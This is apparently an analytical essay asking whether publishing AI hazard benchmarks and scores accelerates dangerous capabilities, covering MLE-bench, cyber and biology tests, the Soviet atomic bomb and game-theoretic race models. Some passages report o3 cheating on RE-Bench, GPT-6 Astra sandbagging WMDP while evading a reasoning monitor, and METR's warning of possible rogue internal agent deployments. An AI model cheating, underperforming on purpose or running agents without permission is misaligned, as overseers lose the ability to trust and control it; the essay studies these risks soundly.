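Many developers have optimized their agents for this test. OpenAI's leaderboard lists 14 agent systems that came after the original three. By February 2026, the best score without known leaks was 61.3%, while agents whose makers disclosed the use of leaked answers scored up to 77.8%. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, has since reported 70.7% in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. Some of these scores may be inflated by about five points, because in four of the 75 competitions the agent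 can read files that give away answers.

Much of the rise didn't require better models. Famou-Agent went from 43.6% to 59.6% in eleven weeks while using the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That put it within two points of the best leak-free agents of early 2026, which used the newer Gemini 3 Pro. R&D-Agent gained about 13 points between its o1-preview version (22.4%) and its GPT-5 version (35.1%). Its makers may have also improved the software in the meantime, but it had only half as long to work with GPT-5, so the newer model may have added more than 13 points. Even so, the software around the models probably accounts for more than half of the 44 points between the first leaderboard score and the best leak-free score in February.

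That software may help with other work or only with Kaggle competitions. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent won medals in 40.9% of the 22 easiest competitions when it started from nothing and in 77.3% after it had accumulated skills over several rounds. Accumulated experience is useful to human engineers too, but the second figure doesn't measure the agent's success rate on unfamiliar problems. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains carry over. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train language models, their agent did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Code running a more expensive model.

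### Training models on tasks derived from MLE-bench

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meta went beyond agent software and trained the models themselves. Their work is a documented case of a hazard test becoming a training environment.

The team started with 60 competitions from MLE-bench, drawn from all of it except the 22 easiest. Other AI models extracted the structure of each competition and moved it to a new subject, so that a task about classifying animal pictures might become one about damaged roads. This produced 848 new training tasks. Reinforcement learning on the original competitions would have been too slow, because every attempt involves training a model on a large dataset. The team gave each new task only 50 to 200 examples, which cut the average running time from 196 seconds to 14. The reward copied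 Kaggle's scale, with some credit for beating the median competitor and more for each grade of medal.

After training, the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, won medals in six of the 22 held-out competitions (27.3%), up from three (13.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, did only slightly better in the same set-up, at 31.8%. But a gain of three medals could easily be luck. On a second benchmark of 62 other competitions, the model's score relative to human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one agent and from 26.0 to 28.7 with another. It seems to have learned something real, though how much it improved depended on the agent software around it.

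The team also tried a cruder method, in which the model imitated Claude's attempts at the 60 original competitions. This raised its medal rate on the held-back MLE-bench competitions to 22.7%, close to the first method's result. But on the second benchmark, its score fell from 29.1 to 7.3 with one agent and rose slightly with the other.

This work helps groups with small, downloadable models more than it helps OpenAI or Google. MLE-bench saved the team the work of selecting competitions, preparing the data and writing graders. This probably saved no more than a few months, since Kaggle's competitions were already public and AIDE's makers had been targeting them before MLE-bench existed. Other researchers have also built training tasks of this kind. The 2025 survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* mentions MLGym, which lets people train agents on machine-learning tasks by reinforcement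 learning.

Companies would want these agents even if no test existed, because businesses pay for data analysis and predictive models. I therefore expect that most of the underlying ability would have arrived at about the same time anyway, and that a good part of the rise in the score is specific to MLE-bench.

### RE-Bench and OpenAI's research intern

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, is closer to the daily work of AI companies, but it hasn't attracted comparable competition. In each of its seven tasks, an agent must make a model more accurate or a program faster. METR compared agents with 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts scored slightly higher. METR later used the tasks in calculating time horizons.

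RE-Bench has only seven tasks, too few to make a good training set. According to the same survey, evaluators also inspect its results by hand and need a reference solution. Close inspection is warranted because METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts. Developers want the abilities that RE-Bench measures, but they can get them by training on their own code and experiments.

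OpenAI has publicly set target dates for automating its own research. In a livestream, the company said it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called these goals the "core thrust of our research program" (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

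On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, the intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is still due by March 2028.

OpenAI's safety framework lists the same abilities as a danger. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. The "Critical" threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a sustained fivefold speed-up in producing a new generation of models. An intern-level model falls short of High by definition. An automated researcher that chooses its own questions would almost certainly pass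 High and might approach Critical, so by setting a date for one, OpenAI has in effect scheduled the crossing of one of its own capability thresholds.

OpenAI says it has not yet crossed the High threshold. It judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High in December 2025, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra below High too, three days before the company announced its intern. Both announcements can be true, since more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, which fits an intern better than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI declared the goal met by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and it also decides for itself whether a model is High. A company in that position has a reason to make the same system sound more capable to customers than to regulators.

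As evidence for the intern, OpenAI counted how much its researchers used agents, which by mid-August were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. It also used a classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. None of the evidence came from MLE-bench or RE-Bench. OpenAI's measures, which nobody else has, are much closer to the company's real work than the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. If OpenAI's managers need a target, these measures are a better one than any published hazard test.

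The company also had plenty of reason to pursue the goal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that products such as Codex and Claude Code automate software engineering, a key part of AI research. Improving these products brings in revenue from customers and speeds up the developer's own research. Published tests have probably caused almost none of the leading developers' progress in AI research, at least through the target effect.

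### Cybersecurity as a hazard and a product

Researchers at Stanford released Cybench in August 2024 to help developers and governments judge the cyber risk from AI models. It has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of them without hints, and no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

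CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, followed in June 2025. It tests whether an agent can reproduce 1,507 known weaknesses in 188 real software projects. The best combination of agent and model reproduced 11.9% of them. The test is more realistic than a competition, which also makes it useful to defenders, because maintainers need to reproduce a weakness before they can fix it.

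Researchers soon began training models for such tests. In 2025 a group that included Amazon staff published two projects. Cyber-Zero used AI models to reconstruct plausible attempts at security exercises from solutions that human competitors had posted online. CTF-Dojo set up 658 exercises that a computer could run and trained models on 486 successful attempts. The projects reported gains of up to 13.1 and 11.6 percentage points, respectively, across three tests, including Cybench.

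The researchers in this work used Cybench to measure their models' progress and took none of the training tasks from it. Security competitions had been producing exercises and published solutions for decades, and two other tests could have shown the same gains. Without Cybench, the researchers would probably have trained almost the same models, but their results would have been slightly less convincing.

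Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) matters more because it describes a leading developer deliberately improving a model in a hazardous field. Anthropic said attackers were already using AI and defenders needed to keep up. During the development of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small research team worked on the model's ability to find and repair weaknesses in code and to test simulated networks. The team avoided improving abilities that would clearly favour attackers, such as writing malicious software.

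Anthropic then used hazard tests to show that the work had succeeded. Given ten attempts at each task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench, up from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7 about seven months earlier. On CyberGym, it reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities within a limit of $2 each, and 66.7% of a sample when given 30 attempts.

These figures can't show how much the small team contributed, because Sonnet 4.5 was also better at programming than its predecessor. Anthropic did not say that it had trained on either test. With the tests, the team could check its progress and the company could advertise it. But Anthropic decided to improve the model because of its view of what defenders needed, and it could have measured the result with private exercises. Publishing the tests may have made the work somewhat easier to direct and justify, but is unlikely to have brought the ability forward by more than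 a small part of those seven months.

By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced its own capture-the-flag set and a public test called CVE-Bench with newer tests, because its models were scoring near the maximum on the old ones. One replacement, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known weaknesses in a browser component. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

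OpenAI thinks that score may be inflated because Astra had learned about old weaknesses in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the weakness it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from weaknesses disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Sol scored 5.5% on it and Astra scored 39.0%. On SRE-Bench, which uses privately written programs to avoid the same problem, the score for a single attempt rose from 55.9% to 88.0%.

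So the perfect score on the public test is a poor measure of how good Astra is, but Astra did improve on Sol. OpenAI judged it to be the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the training was aimed at security. Some of the gain must have come with better programming skills, which customers were already paying for. OpenAI also sells the security skills more directly. Astra refuses advanced requests such as writing an exploit, but the company plans to relax these limits for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

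### Biology, where the incentives split

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to automate scientific research, released LAB-Bench in July 2024 as a goal for builders of AI scientists. It contained more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as searching the literature, reading figures, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. That December, FutureHouse's Aviary project trained small language models as agents on tasks that included LAB-Bench questions about literature and DNA. On several tasks, these agents matched or beat both human experts and leading models, with running costs up to 100 times lower.

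AI companies then added parts of LAB-Bench to their risk assessments, because someone making a biological weapon would also have to correct failed protocols. OpenAI rewrote 108 protocol questions so that models must write their own answers. Astra scored 41.4%, below OpenAI's warning level of 54%. That level corresponds to a strong result among 19 scientists with doctorates.

FutureHouse's agents are the clearest case in biology of a developer optimizing for a test that companies also use to measure hazard. But FutureHouse would have trained them whether or not anyone considered the LAB-Bench questions a sign of danger. The benchmark itself may have helped, since FutureHouse made it partly to guide its own work, though it would presumably have written something similar for internal use.

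SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with other researchers and published the results in April 2025. Its 322 questions, some with images, ask about practical problems in virology experiments. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists. Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI ran the test, and 57.8% when SecureBio left out the questions Astra refused to answer.

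Virology test scores rose 12 to 14 points in about 17 months, with no public sign that anyone trained for the test. Models have probably improved because they know more biology and reason better about images and experiments, and the test itself has probably contributed almost nothing. Drug companies and university laboratories want those general skills, and a developer can't easily provide them without also raising the virology score.

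WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, came with a method for lowering a model's score on it. Its makers, led by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, published more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in March 2024. They also described an "unlearning" technique, which alters a trained model so that it can no longer use certain knowledge. The technique lowered one small model's biology score from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, while the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about a point.

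Other researchers have since used WMDP in the same way. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by other methods. This was training towards a hazard, but it was done to test whether the protection would hold.

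Leading models had little room to improve on WMDP, since GPT-4 already got about 82% of the biology questions right when the test came out. OpenAI now uses WMDP to study whether a model can hide what it knows, which would make a low score weaker evidence of safety. When testers told Astra to do badly on 400 of the questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time.

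Refusals also make the biology scores harder to interpret. Astra correctly answered 63.3% of a set of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90.0%, above the warning level of 80%. The company attributed most of the large jumps in its adjusted biology scores to safety training that leads models to refuse. A model that refuses more often could therefore look more dangerous on a chart of those scores.

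### What the companies advertise

Launch announcements show which scores a company expects customers to admire. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's perfect ExploitBench score alongside its results in advanced mathematics and abstract reasoning. Further down, a table of five cybersecurity tests compares Astra with Sol and, where figures exist, with Anthropic's models. The same announcement later warns that old weaknesses may have affected the results and states that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

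The virology test, the protocol questions and WMDP don't appear in the announcement at all. It presents biology through tests of genetics, medicinal chemistry and general life science. The system card contains the biology hazard scores, some of which allow a direct comparison between the two models:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | In the launch announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
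| ExploitBench | Cyber hazard | 78.5% | 100% | Yes |
| ExploitBench, recent weaknesses | Cyber hazard | 5.5% | 39.0% | Yes |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Cyber hazard | 55.9% | 88.0% | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Cyber hazard | 30.3% | 42.4% | Yes |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Biology hazard | 66.5% | 65.9% | No |
| Virus packaging prediction (correlation) | Biology hazard | 0.529 | 0.528 | No |
| SHP2 protein prediction (*R*²) | Biology hazard | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
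| GeneBench Pro | Commercial biology | 32.3% | 37.1% | Yes |
| LifeSciBench | Commercial biology | 59.9% | 60.3% | Yes |

From one model to the next, cyber scores rose sharply and most biology hazard scores barely moved. Biology may simply have been harder to improve, since the commercial biology scores barely moved either. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI pushed cyber capabilities and held back hazardous biology ones. The virology score is missing, but a company might leave it out either because it wouldn't impress customers or because it didn't want to draw attention to a way of misusing the model.

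Companies advertise scores on biology hazard tests when customers want the skill being tested. Anthropic had used LAB-Bench to assess biological risk. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it announced that Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.83 on the benchmark's protocol questions, compared with 0.79 for human experts. Those questions involve correcting protocols, which is ordinary work at a drug company.

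For AI research, companies advertise the ability itself rather than a test score. On September 29, Altman told an audience of developers that OpenAI now had an AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). The Astra announcement includes several programming tests and one data science test, but not MLE-bench.

### Demand and ease of training

Developers most clearly optimize hazardous capabilities that they can also sell. Commercial demand explains why companies boast about their models' skill at exploiting software and correcting protocols, and why nobody publicly competes for the top score on the virology test. Test format might seem to explain this pattern equally well, since MLE-bench, Cybench and CyberGym are public and automatically graded, whereas SecureBio doesn't post its virology questions for download.

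WMDP and RE-Bench help to separate the two explanations. WMDP is public and very easy to grade, yet most of the visible work on it has aimed to lower scores. Ease of training evidently isn't enough to make developers compete on a test, although high early scores on WMDP also left little room for improvement. RE-Bench measures skills that AI companies badly want, but it has few tasks and needs careful checking, and developers haven't competed on it publicly. Many developers seem to compete on a test only when there is a market for the skill and the format is convenient.

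This weakens the case that publishing hazard tests speeds up the hazards. The tests developers are most eager to beat measure abilities they would have pursued anyway, so the tests they most visibly optimize for speed up development the least. A test could have more effect if it measures an ability that has buyers but that nobody has yet found an easy way to measure. The first evaluators to write hundreds of automatically graded tasks for such an ability may save developers work, as MLE-bench did to a small extent for the group at Meta.

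## Whether published results tell rivals and investors what is achievable

A published score can speed up development even if nobody trains on the test, because people learn from it that a goal is achievable. The effect is largest on people who doubted that it was. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion trying to build a capability that would earn it $3 billion. If its managers think the chance of success is 30%, they expect to earn $0.9 billion and turn the project down. If a rival's published result raises their estimate to 90%, they expect to earn $2.7 billion and go ahead. Managers who already put the chance at 80% would have funded the project without seeing the result.

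Knowing that a rival has solved a problem also helps a team keep going. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a problem has a solution, and that if it does, each serious attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. After three failures, they should put the chance that a solution exists at only 11%, and they may well give up. A team that knows a rival has succeeded can treat the same three failures as bad luck.

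Three terms from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) help distinguish what a score can reveal. An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without details, and Bostrom includes the mere demonstration that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so pointing out the promising ones saves an attacker a lot of searching. A signaling hazard arises when a message reveals something about its sender. Bostrom's example is a scholar who avoids a subject popular with cranks so as not to be taken for one. Similarly, a high score on a dangerous capability test reveals how far the model's developer has got.

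Keeping the test tasks secret removes none of these. It protects only against what Bostrom calls a data hazard, such as the release of a pathogen's genetic sequence.

### What Hiroshima told the Soviet Union

Shevlane and colleagues took their comparison with the atomic bomb from the philosopher Toby Ord. On this view, the bomb's most valuable secret was that it could be built. The idea goes back to the late 1940s, when scientists argued that the bomb had only one secret, which Hiroshima had revealed, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015). The scientists were resisting calls for more secrecy, so they had a reason to play down the value of other information about the bomb.

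The Soviet Union had good evidence that a bomb was feasible well before Hiroshima. By 1942 its spies had obtained a British government committee's report saying so, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Stalin approved a programme, but it was short of uranium and equipment and moved slowly. After Hiroshima he immediately ordered a crash programme and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for anything he needed.

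The bombing clearly had a large effect, but a lot else had changed since 1942. The German army was advancing into the Soviet Union then, and by August 1945 Germany had surrendered. The British report was also less convincing than an explosion, since Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected it was disinformation. According to Holloway, Stalin's immediate fear in 1945 was that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. Seeing a rival use a bomb seems to have moved him more than learning that one was possible.

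It's hard to say how much time the knowledge saved. The historian Michael Gordin told the Carnegie Council (2010) that the Americans had not been sure until about 1943 that a bomb was possible, a doubt the Soviets no longer had after Hiroshima. Yet the Soviet crash programme took four years, about as long as the American one. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country has built a bomb faster than the Americans did, although every later country knew it would work. The Soviets were working in a country ruined by war, so they might have taken longer without that knowledge. Their main obstacle, though, was a shortage of uranium and heavy industry. The United States had gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium.

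Published details also helped the Soviets. On August 12, 1945, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project. It included only what a well-equipped laboratory could have worked out within a year or two. The Soviets translated and distributed it widely, while Beria let only a few senior people see the roughly 1,000 pages his spies had gathered. Gordin thinks the Soviets would have built a bomb without the spies "in not much longer". A review of his book in the Jackson Free Press says that none of the spy data was crucial and that openly published reports helped most. But in his talk, Gordin called one item from the spies crucial, the news that a plutonium bomb needs an implosion design. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very difficult to measure because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves.

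This history gives some support to publishing a result without the method, but it also shows that secrecy can alert rivals. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start one. An AI company that stops publishing its scores on a hazard test may alert its rivals in the same way.

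The comparison is limited, though, because Stalin learned from the bomb's use at Hiroshima, which is more like a product launch than the publication of a test result. Few AI developers in 2026 can seriously doubt that models will keep improving, so they mostly learn from a new score when an ability will arrive and who has it. If computing power holds AI companies back as uranium held back the Soviets, a rival's score may make them want to go faster without enabling them to.

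### Investors and the press

The clearest sign that anyone uses METR's time horizon chart to decide where to invest is *2026*, an essay Sequoia published in January of that year. In it, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang argue that agents able to work for long periods are already a form of artificial general intelligence. They extend METR's curve at the doubling time of about seven months and conclude that by 2028 agents will reliably complete tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century. They tell company founders that the ambitious version of their plans has just become realistic.

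Investors are paying for what agents will do several years from now, and the chart helps them forecast it. Products show only what agents can do today, so even an investor who used coding agents every day could not get a forecast date such as 2034 from the experience.

But other evidence, not the chart, convinced Grady and Huang that agents had arrived. They describe three steps: ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in late 2024, and the improvement of Claude Code and other coding agents in the weeks before they wrote. They list about ten businesses and models that already do the work of a lawyer, a recruiter or a security tester. They also thank Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, for reading drafts. Investors with such contacts would have heard that agents were improving even if METR had never drawn a chart, though they might have been less precise about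 it and perhaps less confident.

Newspapers and magazines brought the chart to a wider audience. Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times that "techno-optimists" had used it to claim that general AI was close, while people worried about safety had used it as evidence of approaching disaster. Rogé Karma considered in The Atlantic whether the AI boom was a bubble, and used the chart as evidence that it wasn't. Karma's argument is more relevant to the speed of AI development, because investors hold back when they fear a bubble. Still, nobody has traced a particular investment to either article, and extra money speeds up development only if companies can use it to get more chips, electricity and staff.

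The chart may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections in METR's units with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR-style figures from a general capability index and because real work is messier than METR's tasks. Still, it suggests that investors without internal data rely on the chart more than OpenAI and Google do, since the two companies can check it against records of thousands of real tasks and those investors have little other evidence.

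### OpenAI after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but gave only selected organizations access to the model. Most people therefore heard about its results before they could try it, which makes it a better case than most for studying how a rival responds to published results.

About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive security work. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it appeared to be one. But OpenAI's stated reason was that it expected to have more capable models of its own within months. It was also expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme launched in February that gives security workers easier access once they have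 proved their identity. TestingCatalog (2026) traces the wider effort to a grant scheme that began in 2023.

A company can bring forward an announcement in a week, but it can't develop a new ability that quickly. The sequence of models shows that little of OpenAI's progress could have been a reaction. The scores are from CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software weaknesses.

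| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber | |
| Early April | Anthropic discloses Mythos Preview's abilities | |
| April 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber | 79.0% (ordinary GPT-5.4) |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| May 7 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | 81.9% |
| June | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |

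OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.4 before it saw Anthropic's results, and almost certainly did most of the work on GPT-5.5 before then too. The June update is the first model in the table that OpenAI could have changed much in response to those results. OpenAI called the update its strongest model yet for finding weaknesses and helping to repair them. The update gained about four points on CyberGym. On ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn weaknesses into working attacks, it scored 39.5% according to The Decoder, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

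Some of the ExploitGym gain may have come from fewer refusals, since OpenAI deliberately made the cyber model more permissive. The May preview, designed mainly to refuse less, scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, so refusals seem to matter little there. They could matter more when the task is to write an attack. The rest of the gain could be a response to Mythos or the next stage of work OpenAI had already planned.

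OpenAI's public references to Mythos changed between May and June 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) presented the new model as part of years of work with defenders. Its CyberGym chart compared the model with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 73.1%. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* concluded that OpenAI was playing down comparisons with Mythos. By June, according to The Decoder, OpenAI was saying that its updated model outperformed Mythos, scoring 85.6% on CyberGym to Mythos 5's 83.8%. Later that month, Deutscher (2026) covered GPT-5.6 under the headline *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*.

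OpenAI came to use Anthropic's score as a mark to beat, at least in its marketing. It could claim a lead of 1.8 points only because both companies had published results on the same test. This is evidence that published scores intensify competition over who looks best, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's disclosure led OpenAI to develop dangerous capabilities sooner.

### How far behind the followers are

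Developers further behind may learn more from a published result. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In CAISI's April comparison, for example, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a cybersecurity test. The lag is the time a trailing developer takes to reach a score the leader already had.

A short lag doesn't by itself show that followers copy what the leaders publish, because they could also train on the output of the leaders' products, hire their staff or come up with the same ideas independently. Leaks are another possible cause. Bostrom suggests that in military research, secrets may leak faster as the leader gets further ahead. If so, hurrying would not make the leader's advantage last longer, and both sides would just reach more destructive weapons sooner.

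The lag between leaders and followers also doesn't measure the overall pace of progress. If publication brings an ability forward by a month for both groups, the lag stays the same. If publication helps only the followers, it might cut the lag from eight months to seven, but someone who observes only the seven-month lag can't tell that it would otherwise have been longer. Followers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

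### Reporting a danger without ranking companies

Evaluators can limit the signaling hazard by not revealing which company is ahead. METR did this to some extent in its *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then one public report on the whole industry. METR says it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

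METR still warned in the public report that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but concluded that the agents could not have made them highly robust against security measures. Readers learned roughly how dangerous the best internal agents were, but not how the four companies ranked. The idea hazard remained, because anyone could read what such agents might do.

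METR's stated reason for avoiding comparisons had more to do with keeping good relations with the companies than with slowing a race. It lists the decision alongside others made for the same purpose, such as letting any company leave the exercise silently before approving the release of its information. This kind of reporting also prevents customers and legislators from favouring the safer company, because they can't tell which one it is. METR does publish comparisons elsewhere. Its time horizon chart gives a separate figure for each model, though most of those models are public and rivals can test them themselves.

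Companies may worry about their rivals even when they know little about them. In the late 1940s the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union, and American estimates of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb ranged from two years to never. According to Gordin, the newly formed Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, favoured an early date, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, favoured a late one. An AI company that knows little about its rivals could likewise believe whatever suits the people asking for a bigger budget.

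### Separating a test result from other news

Rivals have many ways to find out what a company can do. Bostrom mentions watching how it makes and markets its products, taking the products apart and hiring its employees. A demonstration on stage or a customer's enthusiastic post can reveal the same ability as a dangerous capability evaluation. If a product launch in June would have shown everyone the ability anyway, publishing an evaluation result in April can bring their reaction forward by about two months at most, and publishing it on launch day gives them almost no head start.

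This limit is weaker for abilities that a launch doesn't reveal. GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits for ordinary users, so they can't learn how good it is at writing them by using it. Outsiders also can't judge a model's ability to answer dangerous biology questions if it refuses them, or the abilities of a model that a company uses only internally. In these cases, a published evaluation may be the only reliable public evidence for a long time. Published results should therefore add most to what outsiders know when safeguards or secrecy hide the ability. The people who read them may include states and attackers, who are harder to observe than a rival company.

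To isolate the effect of published results, researchers would need a result whose timing was unrelated to other news. METR's revisions might provide one. When METR changes its tasks or method, the published time horizon of an old model can change even though the model hasn't. If chip makers' share prices rose within hours of an upward revision, on a day without other AI news, the revision would be the likely cause. This would show that investors respond to METR's published results, but not that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner because of them.

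Testing whether publishing results speeds up rivals' progress would require comparing abilities with published results to abilities without them. Suppose evaluators measure 20 abilities of a model that outsiders can't use, and a legal delay unrelated to the scores holds up half the results for six months. The evaluators release no tasks or methods for either half. During those six months, rivals' models improve on held-out tests by an average of 8 points on the abilities with published results and 6 points on the others. If scores normally rise by a point a month, the extra 2 points mean that publication put rivals two months ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

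Even this would be hard to interpret. A rival that works on one ability may improve at others, which would make the effect look smaller. And if the gains typically vary by 4 points from one ability to the next, the standard error of the difference is

4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.8

or nearly as large as the effect itself. To reduce it to 0.7 points, evaluators would need about 65 abilities in each group, or 130 in all. Shevlane and colleagues named nine.

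## What models of technology races say about shared information

Nobody has run an experiment like that, but researchers have used game theory to model how rivals in a dangerous race would behave if they could see each other's progress. In the best-known model, this knowledge makes a disaster more likely. The model formalizes Shevlane and colleagues' concern that a company may cut back on safety when it learns from test scores that it has fallen behind.

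### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

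All the teams value the outcomes in the same way:

| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds a working AI | 1 |
| A rival builds a working AI | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, if team 1 wins with probability *p*, its expected payoff is

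*p* *s*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) *s*₂

Cutting safety raises *p* but lowers *s*₁, so a team that cuts too much is likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The result depends partly on *μ*. A team can add at most 1 to its score by cutting safety, so when *μ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and teams have less reason to cut safety.

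### When both capabilities are public

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by a gap Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

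(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level at which the laggard won't overtake it. That level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but show fewer steps.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The laggard can then expect a payoff of 0.2 (half of 0.4) if it lets the leader win, and at most 0.2 if it overtakes. With a gap of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives 1.6, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk of disaster.

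News about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A leader can be careful without losing its lead if it learns that it is far ahead, but not if it learns that a rival is close behind.

### Why knowing more usually adds risk

To find out whether sharing helps on average, Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, a small cut in safety of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also lowers the chance that the team's AI works by *ε*, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time. These effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/2, so both teams choose a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is lower.

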